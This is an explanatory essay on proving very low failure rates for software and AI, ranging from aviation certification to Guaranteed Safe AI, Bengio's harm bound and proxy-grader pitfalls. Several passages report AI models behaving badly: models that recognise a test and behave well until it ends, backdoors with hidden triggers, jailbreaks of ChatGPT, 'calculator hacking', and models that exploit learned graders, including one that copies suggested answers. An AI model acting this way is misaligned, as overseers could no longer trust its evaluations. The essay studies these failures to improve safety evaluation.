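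### What a record without failures predicts

Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini used a Bayesian argument to work out how likely it is to survive another t hours. If the assessor begins with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, the answer is

chance of survival = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without a failure give only an even chance of another thousand without one. The system must already have run for about a billion hours without a failure for the chance of one in the next hour to be as low as one in a billion.

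An assessor can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, but the evidence for that belief must come from outside the test. Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to use such beliefs cautiously.

Littlewood and Strigini defended the 10^−9 figure by considering a whole fleet. A thousand aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year, accumulate about 100 million hours in 30 years. At one failure in a billion hours, the chance of any failure in the fleet's lifetime is about 0.1. Regulators could avoid the problem by accepting a higher failure rate, but at one failure in ten million hours the same fleet would have about ten failures, and each failure of flight-control software could mean a crash.

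### Why backup versions may fail together

Engineers guard against hardware failures by installing several copies of a part and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Copies of one program all contain the same bugs, so developers sometimes ask separate teams to write different versions from the same specification. A system with three versions fails only when at least two are wrong on the same input.

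Suppose each version runs once a second and gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, any pair fails together with probability 10^−12. There are three pairs, so the system fails about three times in a trillion runs, and its probability of failing in an hour is about 1.1 × 10^−8. Testers can measure a rate of one in a million, so independence would let them claim ultra-high reliability from a feasible amount of testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

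Testing the whole system for joint failures takes as long as testing any other ultra-reliable system. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, there would be about three joint failures in 10 billion hours, but suppose the true rate is one in 10 million hours. In 100 years of testing, the developers would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might then conclude that the versions fail independently, when the system fails over 300 times as often as it would if they did.

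Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in an experiment published in 1986. They ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average. If each version had failed at that rate, independently of the others, two or more would have failed together on about 170 inputs. They found far more joint failures than independence would produce, and rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that later experiments by other researchers confirmed this result.

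One reason separately written versions of a program fail together is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood describes another: some inputs are harder than others, which matters even if the teams have nothing in common. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and each version gets a tenth of these wrong, while no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, both fail on a hundredth of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000 overall.

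Redundant versions still tend to be more reliable than single ones, but nobody can say by how much in a particular case. Knight and Leveson could study joint failures only because their programs failed often. Such an experiment can refute the assumption that versions fail independently but can't confirm it for software that almost never fails.

Butler and Finelli apply the same reasoning to formal verification. When proved software and redundant software are both extremely reliable, no experiment can show which is safer, so they conclude that the choice has to rest on extrapolation or non-experimental arguments. Their case against testing is therefore not evidence that formal proof achieves a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

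### Systems that rarely have to act

The long test times come from systems that act many times a second. Butler and Finelli also calculated the time for slower systems with the same limit of 10^−9 over 10 hours, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second:

| How often the system acts | Required failure rate per action | Average test time to the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1 in 360 trillion | 1.14 million years |
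| Once a minute | 1 in 600 billion | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 1 in 10 billion | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1 in 420 million | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 1 in 14 million | 16 days |

A system that acts once a month has about a 1-in-72 chance of acting in any 10-hour period, so it can have a higher chance of failure per action and still meet the same reliability target. Testing to 95% confidence triples the time needed, but its developers could still finish in 48 days.

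Butler and Finelli warn that these times are optimistic, because systems that act less often usually do more work each time, which makes each test longer. Their paper concerned real-time control and excluded such systems, so its conclusion applies to flight controls but not to every system in which a failure could kill people.

A nuclear reactor's protection system, for example, has to act only in an emergency. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 demands without a failure. At one simulated emergency a minute, the test would take 32 days.

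Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of software. Littlewood reports that the original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Before licensing, the assessors had evidence about how the developers had worked, results from a large set of tests, and an analysis of the code with a tool called MALPAS. The tests didn't follow the pattern of demands that the system would meet in use, so the assessors couldn't calculate a failure rate from them. MALPAS also couldn't analyse some of the more complex code. The consensus was that the evidence supported a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, and a review of the whole plant's safety case found this sufficient. Engineers ran a representative test of the kind described above only after licensing. The plant was approved on expert judgement that supported a limit ten times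 weaker than the original, although a statistical test of the original limit was feasible.

Sizewell B also has a much simpler secondary protection system without software. Littlewood uses this arrangement to show how a statistical guarantee and a proof might work together. Suppose tests show that the primary system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and a proof gives the assessors 99% confidence that the secondary system is perfect. Littlewood assumes the worst about the remaining 1%, namely that an imperfect secondary system fails whenever the primary one does. If the primary system's failures are unrelated to whether the secondary system is perfect, then

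P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(secondary is not perfect) = 10^−4 × 10^−2 = 10^−6.

Showing this rate by testing alone would take 4.6 million demands. Littlewood finds this independence assumption more plausible than the one about software versions. The assumption could still be wrong if the designers of both systems misunderstood the same hazard. The 99% is also a judgement that no test of the plant can check.

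### How aviation approves software without measuring a failure rate

Certifiers examine how aircraft software was developed, and regulators do not ask aircraft makers to demonstrate its failure rate. Under a standard called DO-178C, developers write explicit requirements, trace each one to the code and run tests that cover the requirements and the code. The amount of work depends on the software's assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

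An earlier version of the standard, DO-178B (1992), explains the omission. Its drafters looked for ways to estimate the probability of errors that remain after verification. They concluded that the available methods gave results too unreliable for the purpose, so they set no numerical requirement.

Littlewood objects to treating a good process as proof of a good product. There is little data on how reliable software from a given process is, and even good data would describe only the average project. He accepts that competent engineers often judge well, and cites the safety records of recent civil aircraft. But he also cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996 after a software error, as a case where judgement failed. The aircraft records can't demonstrate the required reliability either. If the fleet in Littlewood and Strigini's example flew all its 100 million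 hours without a software failure, the record would support, at 95% confidence, an upper limit of only about 3 failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the usual limit of 1 per billion hours.

For the software with the strictest failure limit, aviation regulators rely on a disciplined process and expert judgement, and they generally don't require a statistical guarantee or a formal proof of the whole program.

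### Machine learning in aircraft

That process doesn't suit machine learning. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, give two reasons. Developers can't trace a neural network's individual weights to requirements. Tests meant to exercise every part of the code also become uninformative, because a single input can activate the whole network and produce 100% coverage.

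The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed additional evidence for learned systems, including a form of PAC bound. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA asks developers to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" and to check them on test data. Such a bound limits the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation, with a chance δ of being wrong. One of EASA's examples uses the VC dimension d, a measure of how flexible a set of models is, and the number of training examples N:

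gap < √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N).

For a network with a VC dimension of one million and 10 million training examples, the bound allows a gap of 55 percentage points. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. It leaves open whether sharper bounds will become usable. For now, it suggests bounds from held-out tests, which require a large separate test set. It also warns that developers who change the model after a poor test result may need a new test set.

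Formal methods have a smaller role in the guidance. EASA calls them promising for showing that a model is robust, but notes that current research appears limited to local evaluations. Developers could use them to search for inputs that mislead the model, then retrain it on those inputs.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only models trained on labelled examples before deployment, and none at assurance levels A or B, the two most demanding. The first edition of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a joint draft standard for machine learning from SAE International and EUROCAE, similarly excludes models that keep learning in service and anything above level C.

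Under these limits, machine learning is not used where the required failure rates are ones that Butler and Finelli considered untestable. Certification guidance for large aircraft generally allows a failure with "major" effects, the category that corresponds to level C, up to once in 100,000 flight hours. About 300,000 representative hours without a failure would support that limit at 95% confidence, and 100 test systems could accumulate those hours in about four months.

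The US Federal Aviation Administration began with a still less critical case, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The network is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. The agency and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to certify the network. The evidence included a description of its operating conditions, its training data and its test results.

The European rules are still incomplete. In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, the first part of a two-stage plan according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue of its concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent during the operation. In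 a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) included generalisation among the questions regulators should ask developers, but gave no numerical limit.

The joint standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot that ended in April 2025, and were then aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

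## The case that powerful AI and hostile users require proof

Aviation's failure limits cover accidental faults, but an attacker searches for inputs that a program handles badly. Suppose developers have shown that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in response to at most one request in a million. Someone who sends ten ordinary requests a day would wait more than 270 years, on average, to get such instructions. An attacker can have a program send 10 million varied requests, and if the chatbot fails at exactly the maximum rate, at least one will almost certainly work. An attacker who understands the chatbot may need only a few dozen. Once a request works, the attacker can reuse it and share it.

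A failure rate is an average that weights each request by how often it occurs. Developers measure it on ordinary users' requests, but attackers can keep sending the request most likely to lead to harm. To be useful against attackers who can find that request, a limit on the chance of failure must hold for every request.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests alone can't justify deploying very capable AI. The 17 co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave, and make it cryptographically hard to detect. A capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

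Nobody had claimed a statistical guarantee for ChatGPT, so that case is mainly evidence against informal testing. The backdoor is a better example because a perfectly run random test would correctly measure a very low failure rate, yet anyone who knew the trigger could make the model fail every time.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that tests can estimate a failure rate. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (At 95% confidence, the zero-failure rule supports only an upper bound of about three in a million.) But the estimate holds only if other people keep behaving as they did during the test, and drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them.

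### Making an untrusted AI prove its work

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had already drawn a more drastic conclusion in *Provably safe systems*. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. If no proof of a system's safety exists, they think a malicious AGI will very likely find a weakness and exploit it. They don't demonstrate this, and a system without a proof may have no weakness. But they argue that nobody could know that, and they want people to be extremely confident of their own safety.

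Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to produce "proof-carrying code", which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips and other equipment would check the proof and run only software that passes. The proposal relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. An AI can't prove a false theorem, however intelligent it becomes, and a simple program on cheap hardware can check each step of a proof. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust.

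They apply this to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a deadly virus. The design software would not output a molecule without a proof that it was safe for people. If the group used other software, the chips would not run it. The DNA synthesis machine and the drones for spreading the virus would also require proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove much about large neural networks, which they call too messy. They want to use networks to discover useful algorithms, then have AI rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with proofs. They also admit that a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to specify, so they would begin with easier ones, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Proving this would be useful, though it wouldn't stop an attacker who steals a password.

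### World model, specification and verifier

The 2024 proposal, which Tegmark and Omohundro also signed, is broader. A "guaranteed safe" system combines an AI with three other parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. An AI proposes a sequence. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin. The verifier calculates an upper limit on the risk that the sequence has a harmful use, and the machine makes the DNA only if that limit is below a cautious threshold. The check doesn't depend on whether the customer is honest about the order's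 purpose or on how often dishonest orders arrive.

It does depend on the world model, and nobody has a complete model of how DNA sequences cause disease. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. Suppose a proof shows that a plan is safe for 1,000 steps according to the model, and the model has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

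(1 − 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 90%.

The proof of perfect safety now gives only a 90% guarantee. The one-in-10,000 figure most likely comes from data or expert judgement. If it is an average over ordinary situations, an attacker can look for the situations where the model is wrong, just as an attacker can look for the failures behind an average failure rate.

A more cautious approach is to build a model that leaves open whatever isn't known. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's co-authors, gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That limit can be true, and enough for a safety proof, without a prediction of the exact temperature. People's behaviour is much harder to predict, so for them the model can list a range of possible behaviours and require the verifier to check them all. But the system must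 then treat whatever the model can't rule out as possible, so a DNA machine with such a model would turn away many harmless orders.

The same defence includes a proposal to shorten the period that a proof has to cover. An advanced controller can run alongside a simple backup. The verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps, and hands control to the backup if it couldn't. This suits a power plant or a robot better than a DNA machine, because nobody can take back a pathogen after delivery.

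### The eleven levels of verification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that outsiders can audit the results and compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more situations |
| 4 | Generates new test inputs automatically, using the system's responses to find ones that fool it |
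| 5 | Does the same, but also looks at the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would eventually cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6, for example by searching the most suspicious areas first |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Establishes a limit that the true probability of failure can't exceed, according to the world model |
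| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for level 8, 9 or 10 on its verification scale when strong guarantees are needed. Level 9 covers limits on the probability of failure, including the limit of zero set by a formal proof that the system never fails. The paper considers level 9 sufficient for a formal proof because people need to understand only the program that checks the proof, not the proof itself. That program can be a few hundred lines long.

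The zero-failure test has no obvious place on this scale. Its tests look like level 2 or 3, but a finite number of them gives a limit on the failure rate with a known confidence, which the scale places only at level 8 or above. This is because levels 6 to 8 measure how many of the possible inputs a verifier has covered, while a zero-failure test estimates how often the system fails in use. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 requests of 20 tokens, and three million random tests would leave practically all of them unexamined.

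To reach level 8 on a large input space, a verifier has to check whole regions at once. The exact counting method of Marzari and colleagues does this for small networks. Even if stopped early, it gives the share of the input space proven safe or unsafe and the share still undecided.

A level 9 limit above zero can be proved without any sampling. Suppose a robot starts one step from its dock and 999 steps from a ledge. Every second it moves one step towards the dock or the ledge, with equal probability, and it stops once it reaches either. Each position's score is its distance from the dock divided by 1,000, so the score starts at 0.001 and is 1 at the ledge. Because the robot is equally likely to move either way, the average score doesn't change from one second to the next. If the robot had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the ledge, the average would rise above 0.001, so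 the chance of a fall is at most one in a thousand. The proof fails if a passer-by can push the robot towards the ledge, because the world model doesn't include people.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore accept the use of probabilities but object to bounds that rest only on a sample of the system's behaviour, because a sample provides little evidence about inputs that someone will choose later.

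### Whether a guarantee must mean zero failures

Omohundro granted that testing can give probabilistic bounds when nobody is attacking the system and the tests resemble its use. He was replying in an online discussion to a participant who had pointed out how little of a computer chip engineers can formally verify today, although chips are much simpler to model than the physical world. The participant suggested developing better simulation tests for AI instead. Omohundro answered that attackers look for the odd cases that tests leave out, such as an input so long that it overflows the memory reserved for it. Such attacks used to require rare skills, but he expected AI to make them common. He still valued testing during development, but thought that every system would eventually need a proof.

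Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs about a model don't extend to the physical world, accused the proposal's supporters of promising failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, pointed out in reply that the specification can contain a probability of harm, and that the verifier can put an upper limit on that probability instead of proving that harm is impossible.

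Dickson still objected that a guarantee that a DNA machine will make a pathogen only 1% of the time is of little interest when a single failure could be a disaster and people will try to misuse the machine. He is right about the 1%, since an attacker with a 1% chance on each attempt has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. But a limit of one in a billion for every possible request would be very useful, because even a million attempts would have at most a one in a thousand chance of producing a pathogen. Dickson's objection therefore applies only to weak limits and doesn't undermine Martínez Suñé's correction.

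Dickson's other argument is harder to answer. He suspects that proving a DNA machine safe with 50% confidence would take nearly as much detailed modelling as proving it with almost 100%. If so, developers would save little work by accepting a probabilistic guarantee. In testing, by contrast, a limit on the failure rate that is ten times higher needs only a tenth as many tests.

### A limit calculated before each action

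In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes safety tests as spot checks that try to judge an AI in general from a few special cases. He would rather estimate the risk of each action just before the AI takes it and block the action if the risk is too high. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out how to limit that risk without knowing exactly how the world works.

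Their system considers many theories, each of which predicts what the system will observe and how likely harm is after any action. Each theory starts with a weight, called its prior, and the system then raises the weights of theories that predict its observations well. One theory, τ*, is true, but the system can't identify it. The aim is to limit the probability of harm that τ* assigns to the proposed action.

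Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. Following the average opinion is risky because the person who is right may be in the minority, but following the most worried member, though safe, may block everything. They compromise by listening to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

To decide which theories are plausible, the system ranks them by current weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that theory and all those above it. The highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps is the limit. Suppose three theories remain:

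| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

With α = 0.05, the system keeps A and B, so the limit is 1%. With α = 0.005, it keeps C as well, and the limit rises to 60%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × P(τ*),

where P(τ*) is the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the limit is valid for every action at every moment. The chance of a wrong bound, δ, now comes from the system's observations instead of a random draw of tests. The observations needn't be independent, and their pattern may change over time, as long as the true theory describes how. Since the limit covers every possible action, it also holds for actions that the AI chose because they looked dangerous. It is the kind of limit that can withstand an attacker.

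The system must include the true theory among those it considers, and the smaller that theory's prior weight, P(τ*), the more theories the system has to keep. Suppose a theory that takes L bits to write down gets a weight of 2^(−L), as in the compression bounds for neural networks. If the true theory takes only 80 bits and δ is 0.05, α would have to be below about 4 × 10^−26. The system would then have to take into account almost any theory that the data hadn't firmly ruled out, and some of those would probably predict disaster.

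The experiment in the paper shows the same trade-off on a small scale. In each episode, an agent has up to 25 turns, and on each turn it picks one of ten actions with different average rewards. The agent seeks high rewards, but if a reward exceeds a certain level, the game explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues chose this rule to mimic conflicts between profit and safety. They ran 10,000 episodes with several guardrails, each of which blocked any action whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold.

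With α close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. In between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a simpler guardrail that averaged the risk over all the theories. The theorem held, but the game had 1,024 theories with equal priors, so 95% confidence required α below about 0.00005, a setting so cautious that the agent was nearly useless.

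The risk threshold for each action also has to be far below the total risk people would accept. A guardrail given the true theory still allowed many explosions when it permitted a 10% risk per action. If every action carried that risk, 93% of full-length episodes would end in an explosion.

A computer can calculate every weight exactly for 1,024 theories but not for the real world, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the weights and find the cautious theories. Bengio expects such estimates to improve with more computing power, so that greater capability would make the guardrail safer. But *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* places an estimate that merely converges at level 6 or 7 of the verifier scale. The network can also make mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the AI hasn't learned to find loopholes in it. Until someone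 answers that question, an attacker could look for actions whose risk the network underestimates.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas and first directed by Dalrymple. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, the original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) described nine teams that would develop quantitative safety guarantees for particular applications.

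The plan changed because AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he had cancelled a competition to train specialised AI for the programme because he now expected many of the necessary skills to appear in commercial models anyway. He said he would probably have chosen no winner. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to open-source tools that let AI systems write proofs and people check them.

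Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, says the change was also made because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page adds that rapid progress disproved the hope that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI behind it, so it can't protect a water company from an attacker who uses a different model. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to proving the security of software and hardware that attackers might target.

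The evidence for proof is strongest in this area. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which attack teams spent a long time trying to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Formally verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood the attacks. But the work needed for a proof grew steeply with the size of the software, and ARIA wants to find out whether AI can change that. In its call for projects, ARIA (2026) argues that fewer software weaknesses would let defenders concentrate on the remaining dangers and make successful attacks more expensive.

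ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's case for the funding call, says teams will work in eight-week sprints so they can adjust their goals as AI improves.

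The programme still uses probabilities. Ammann's plan allows specifications that limit how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing. It also includes scores like the one for the robot near the ledge. A neural network proposes the score, and a small trusted program checks that it has the required properties.

Most of the results so far are groundwork. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams that together aim to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Some of these teams have finished. Another team, working on medicine supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The results that ARIA highlights do not include an AI system operating under a proven limit on harm. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

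## Whether the tests resemble real use

AI developers still rely mainly on tests. A failure-rate bound derived from tests applies only to the mix of inputs tested. The mix in real use may differ, and the difference can be much larger than any useful bound.

Suppose a driverless car's camera software fails on every picture of a snow-covered road and no others. Snow appears in 0.01% of the test pictures, so the failure rate on the test mix is 0.01%. The software has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 tests needed to certify a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and that limit would be correct for the test mix. In a region where 5% of pictures show snow, the same software fails 5% of the time, 50 times the certified limit.

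Cleverer analysis of the same results can't fix this. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a similar example of a car in snow and works out how wrong an evaluator must be. Take two models that behave identically except on one kind of input, where the first is safe and the second always fails. This kind makes up a share p of the tests and a share q of real use. Unless it turns up among the m random tests, the evaluator can't tell which model is which. For at least one of the two, any estimate of the failure rate in use will be wrong on average by at least

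(q/4) × (1 − p)^m.

In the snow example, this is 0.93 percentage points after 2,995 tests, about nine times the limit the tests were meant to establish.

If 5% of the test pictures had shown snow, a random sample of 59 would have given a 95% chance of finding the fault. Testing for snow is easy once someone knows it matters.

### When the mix of inputs drifts

OpenAI has measured how much ordinary drift affects ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Other AI models checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real traffic and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four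 releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

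Drift caused little of that error. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer both older and newer conversations under the same conditions, and found that the change in conversations alone produced errors of up to a factor of about 2.5. The larger errors came mostly from differences between the test set-up and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently in the test.

A developer who trusted the 2.5 figure could aim for a failure rate of 0.04% in testing to claim 0.1% in use, which would take about 7,500 failure-free tests instead of 2,995. But 2.5 describes one past release and doesn't limit what the next group of users will do.

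Tests drawn from live traffic are the most direct way to correct for drift, but they require existing users, so they can't support the first release of a new kind of product. They also miss rare misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. They also left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Outside auditors don't normally have access to a company's traffic, although the method still gave useful but weaker predictions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

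If developers know how the mix has changed, they can reweight old tests instead of collecting new ones. Suppose snow makes up 1% of the held-out pictures but 5% of those seen in use. In a reweighted version of conformal prediction, each snow picture counts about five times as much when the developers set the threshold, and each other picture counts slightly less. The loss of precision is modest here, with 3,000 reweighted pictures giving about the same precision as 2,600 drawn from the new mix. However, the method needs the right weights and at least some snow pictures. If only 0.01% of pictures showed snow, a sample of 3,000 would probably contain none.

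Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold as the system runs, so nobody needs to know how the mix of inputs has changed. With a target miss rate of 5%, each miss moves the threshold to make the next answer sets larger, and each success moves it back by 1/19 as much. Over a long run, the miss rate approaches 5% whatever order the inputs arrive in.

This requires someone to find out the right answer soon after each prediction. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. With a typical step size (0.005), a system that starts at the 5% target could miss eleven times in a row at the start of a snowstorm before its sets grew to include every possible answer and became useless. Khosravi and Huo (2026), who study language models inside regulated organisations, object to this averaging because an operator there wants a certificate that holds at every moment on its own stream of cases.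 They point out that standard conformal methods can't provide one either, because those methods assume that the order of the cases carries no information.

A more cautious approach is to prove a limit on the failure rate for every distribution within some distance of the test mix. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, then the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in testing. In the example, snow is 500 times as common in use as in the tests. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.1% in use, the developers would have to show a rate of at most one in 500,000 in testing, which takes about 1.5 million failure-free tests.

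The allowance He and colleagues suggested for errors in a traffic model is another bound of this kind. It adds the share of probability that has moved, here 4.99 percentage points, to the limit from testing. The total of 5.09% is correct but too high for anyone who needs 0.1%. *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* applies the general idea to autonomous systems, using ranges of probability instead of single values so that the guarantee holds over a large family of distributions. Someone still has to decide how large the family should be, which can't be determined from the original tests.

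The remaining option is to stop the system when conditions go outside those tested. Bensalem and colleagues proposed a monitor that does this, and Prashant and Easwaran tried to limit how often such a monitor misses these conditions in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*. Their monitor uses a neural network to compress each camera image into a small set of numbers. Known images define a familiar region, and random samples of the compressed data give a PAC bound on how often the monitor accepts an unfamiliar image. They checked the bound in CARLA, a driving simulator.

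The researchers couldn't sample unfamiliar images directly, because nobody can list every image that might turn up. The bound therefore depends on how well the network has learned what familiar images look like. Narrowing what counts as familiar catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more normal ones. In the snowy region, a car that handed over control whenever it detected snow would do so for 5% of its pictures, and it would need a safe way to stop or a driver ready to take over.

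### When the tests share an error

The zero-failure rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 weld photographs come from 30 batches of 100, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction for clustered samples divides the number of tests by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The photographs then count as about 275 independent tests, and zero failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Developers can fix this by taking fewer photographs from each of many more batches.

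People can't read millions of a language model's answers, so developers train another model to grade them, and this grader can create a dependence that is harder to see. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), examines training methods that impose a safety constraint with a stated probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes one such method. The method trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm, and releases a system only if it passes a held-out safety test.

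The workshop paper finds that learned evaluators and inferred feedback can introduce dependencies that the certificates assume are absent. A system can then appear certified while it violates the constraint. Suppose the harm-scoring model gives low scores to dangerous instructions when they appear in a story. Training rewards low harm scores, so the system may learn to tell more such stories. If the same model then grades the safety test, it passes them all. Testing with new prompts doesn't help, because the system now tends to produce the kind of answer the grader misjudges.

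*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how large the gap between a measured score and true accuracy can become. The researchers trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, using a learned score in place of the correct answers. Each problem came with a suggested answer, which was right about 30% of the time. By the end of training, the score had risen to 0.959 out of 1, but true accuracy had fallen from a peak of 82% to 32%. The model was by then copying the suggestion 99.7% of the time.

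Checking 5% of the answers against the truth prevented this, provided the method gave the checked answers the correct weight. Simply mixing them in with the scores left accuracy at 32%, and checking 20% of the answers raised it only to 45%. One of the successful methods used 5,384 checks, including 4,096 to set up the scoring model.

The ICLR paper derives sufficient conditions for a certificate to become valid again. A closely related workshop paper, *Towards Statistical Verification of Fairness in Agentic Alignment*, attributes the failure to the difference between proxy feedback and the truth, so a repair has to measure or limit that difference. *ProxyGuard* (2026) states such a condition for studies that replace real data with synthetic or borrowed data. Researchers must draw a fresh random sample from the real target and must not use it to build the proxy, train, calibrate, or choose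 thresholds and requirements.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn a small sample of human labels into a correction for an AI judge. Suppose the judge flags a share t of the bad answers and a share f of the good ones. A system whose failure rate is exactly ε will then have a share

f + (t − f) × ε

of its answers flagged. The developers estimate t and f from the human labels, run the judge on a much larger set, and certify the system only if the flagged share is far enough below this value to allow for errors in both estimates.

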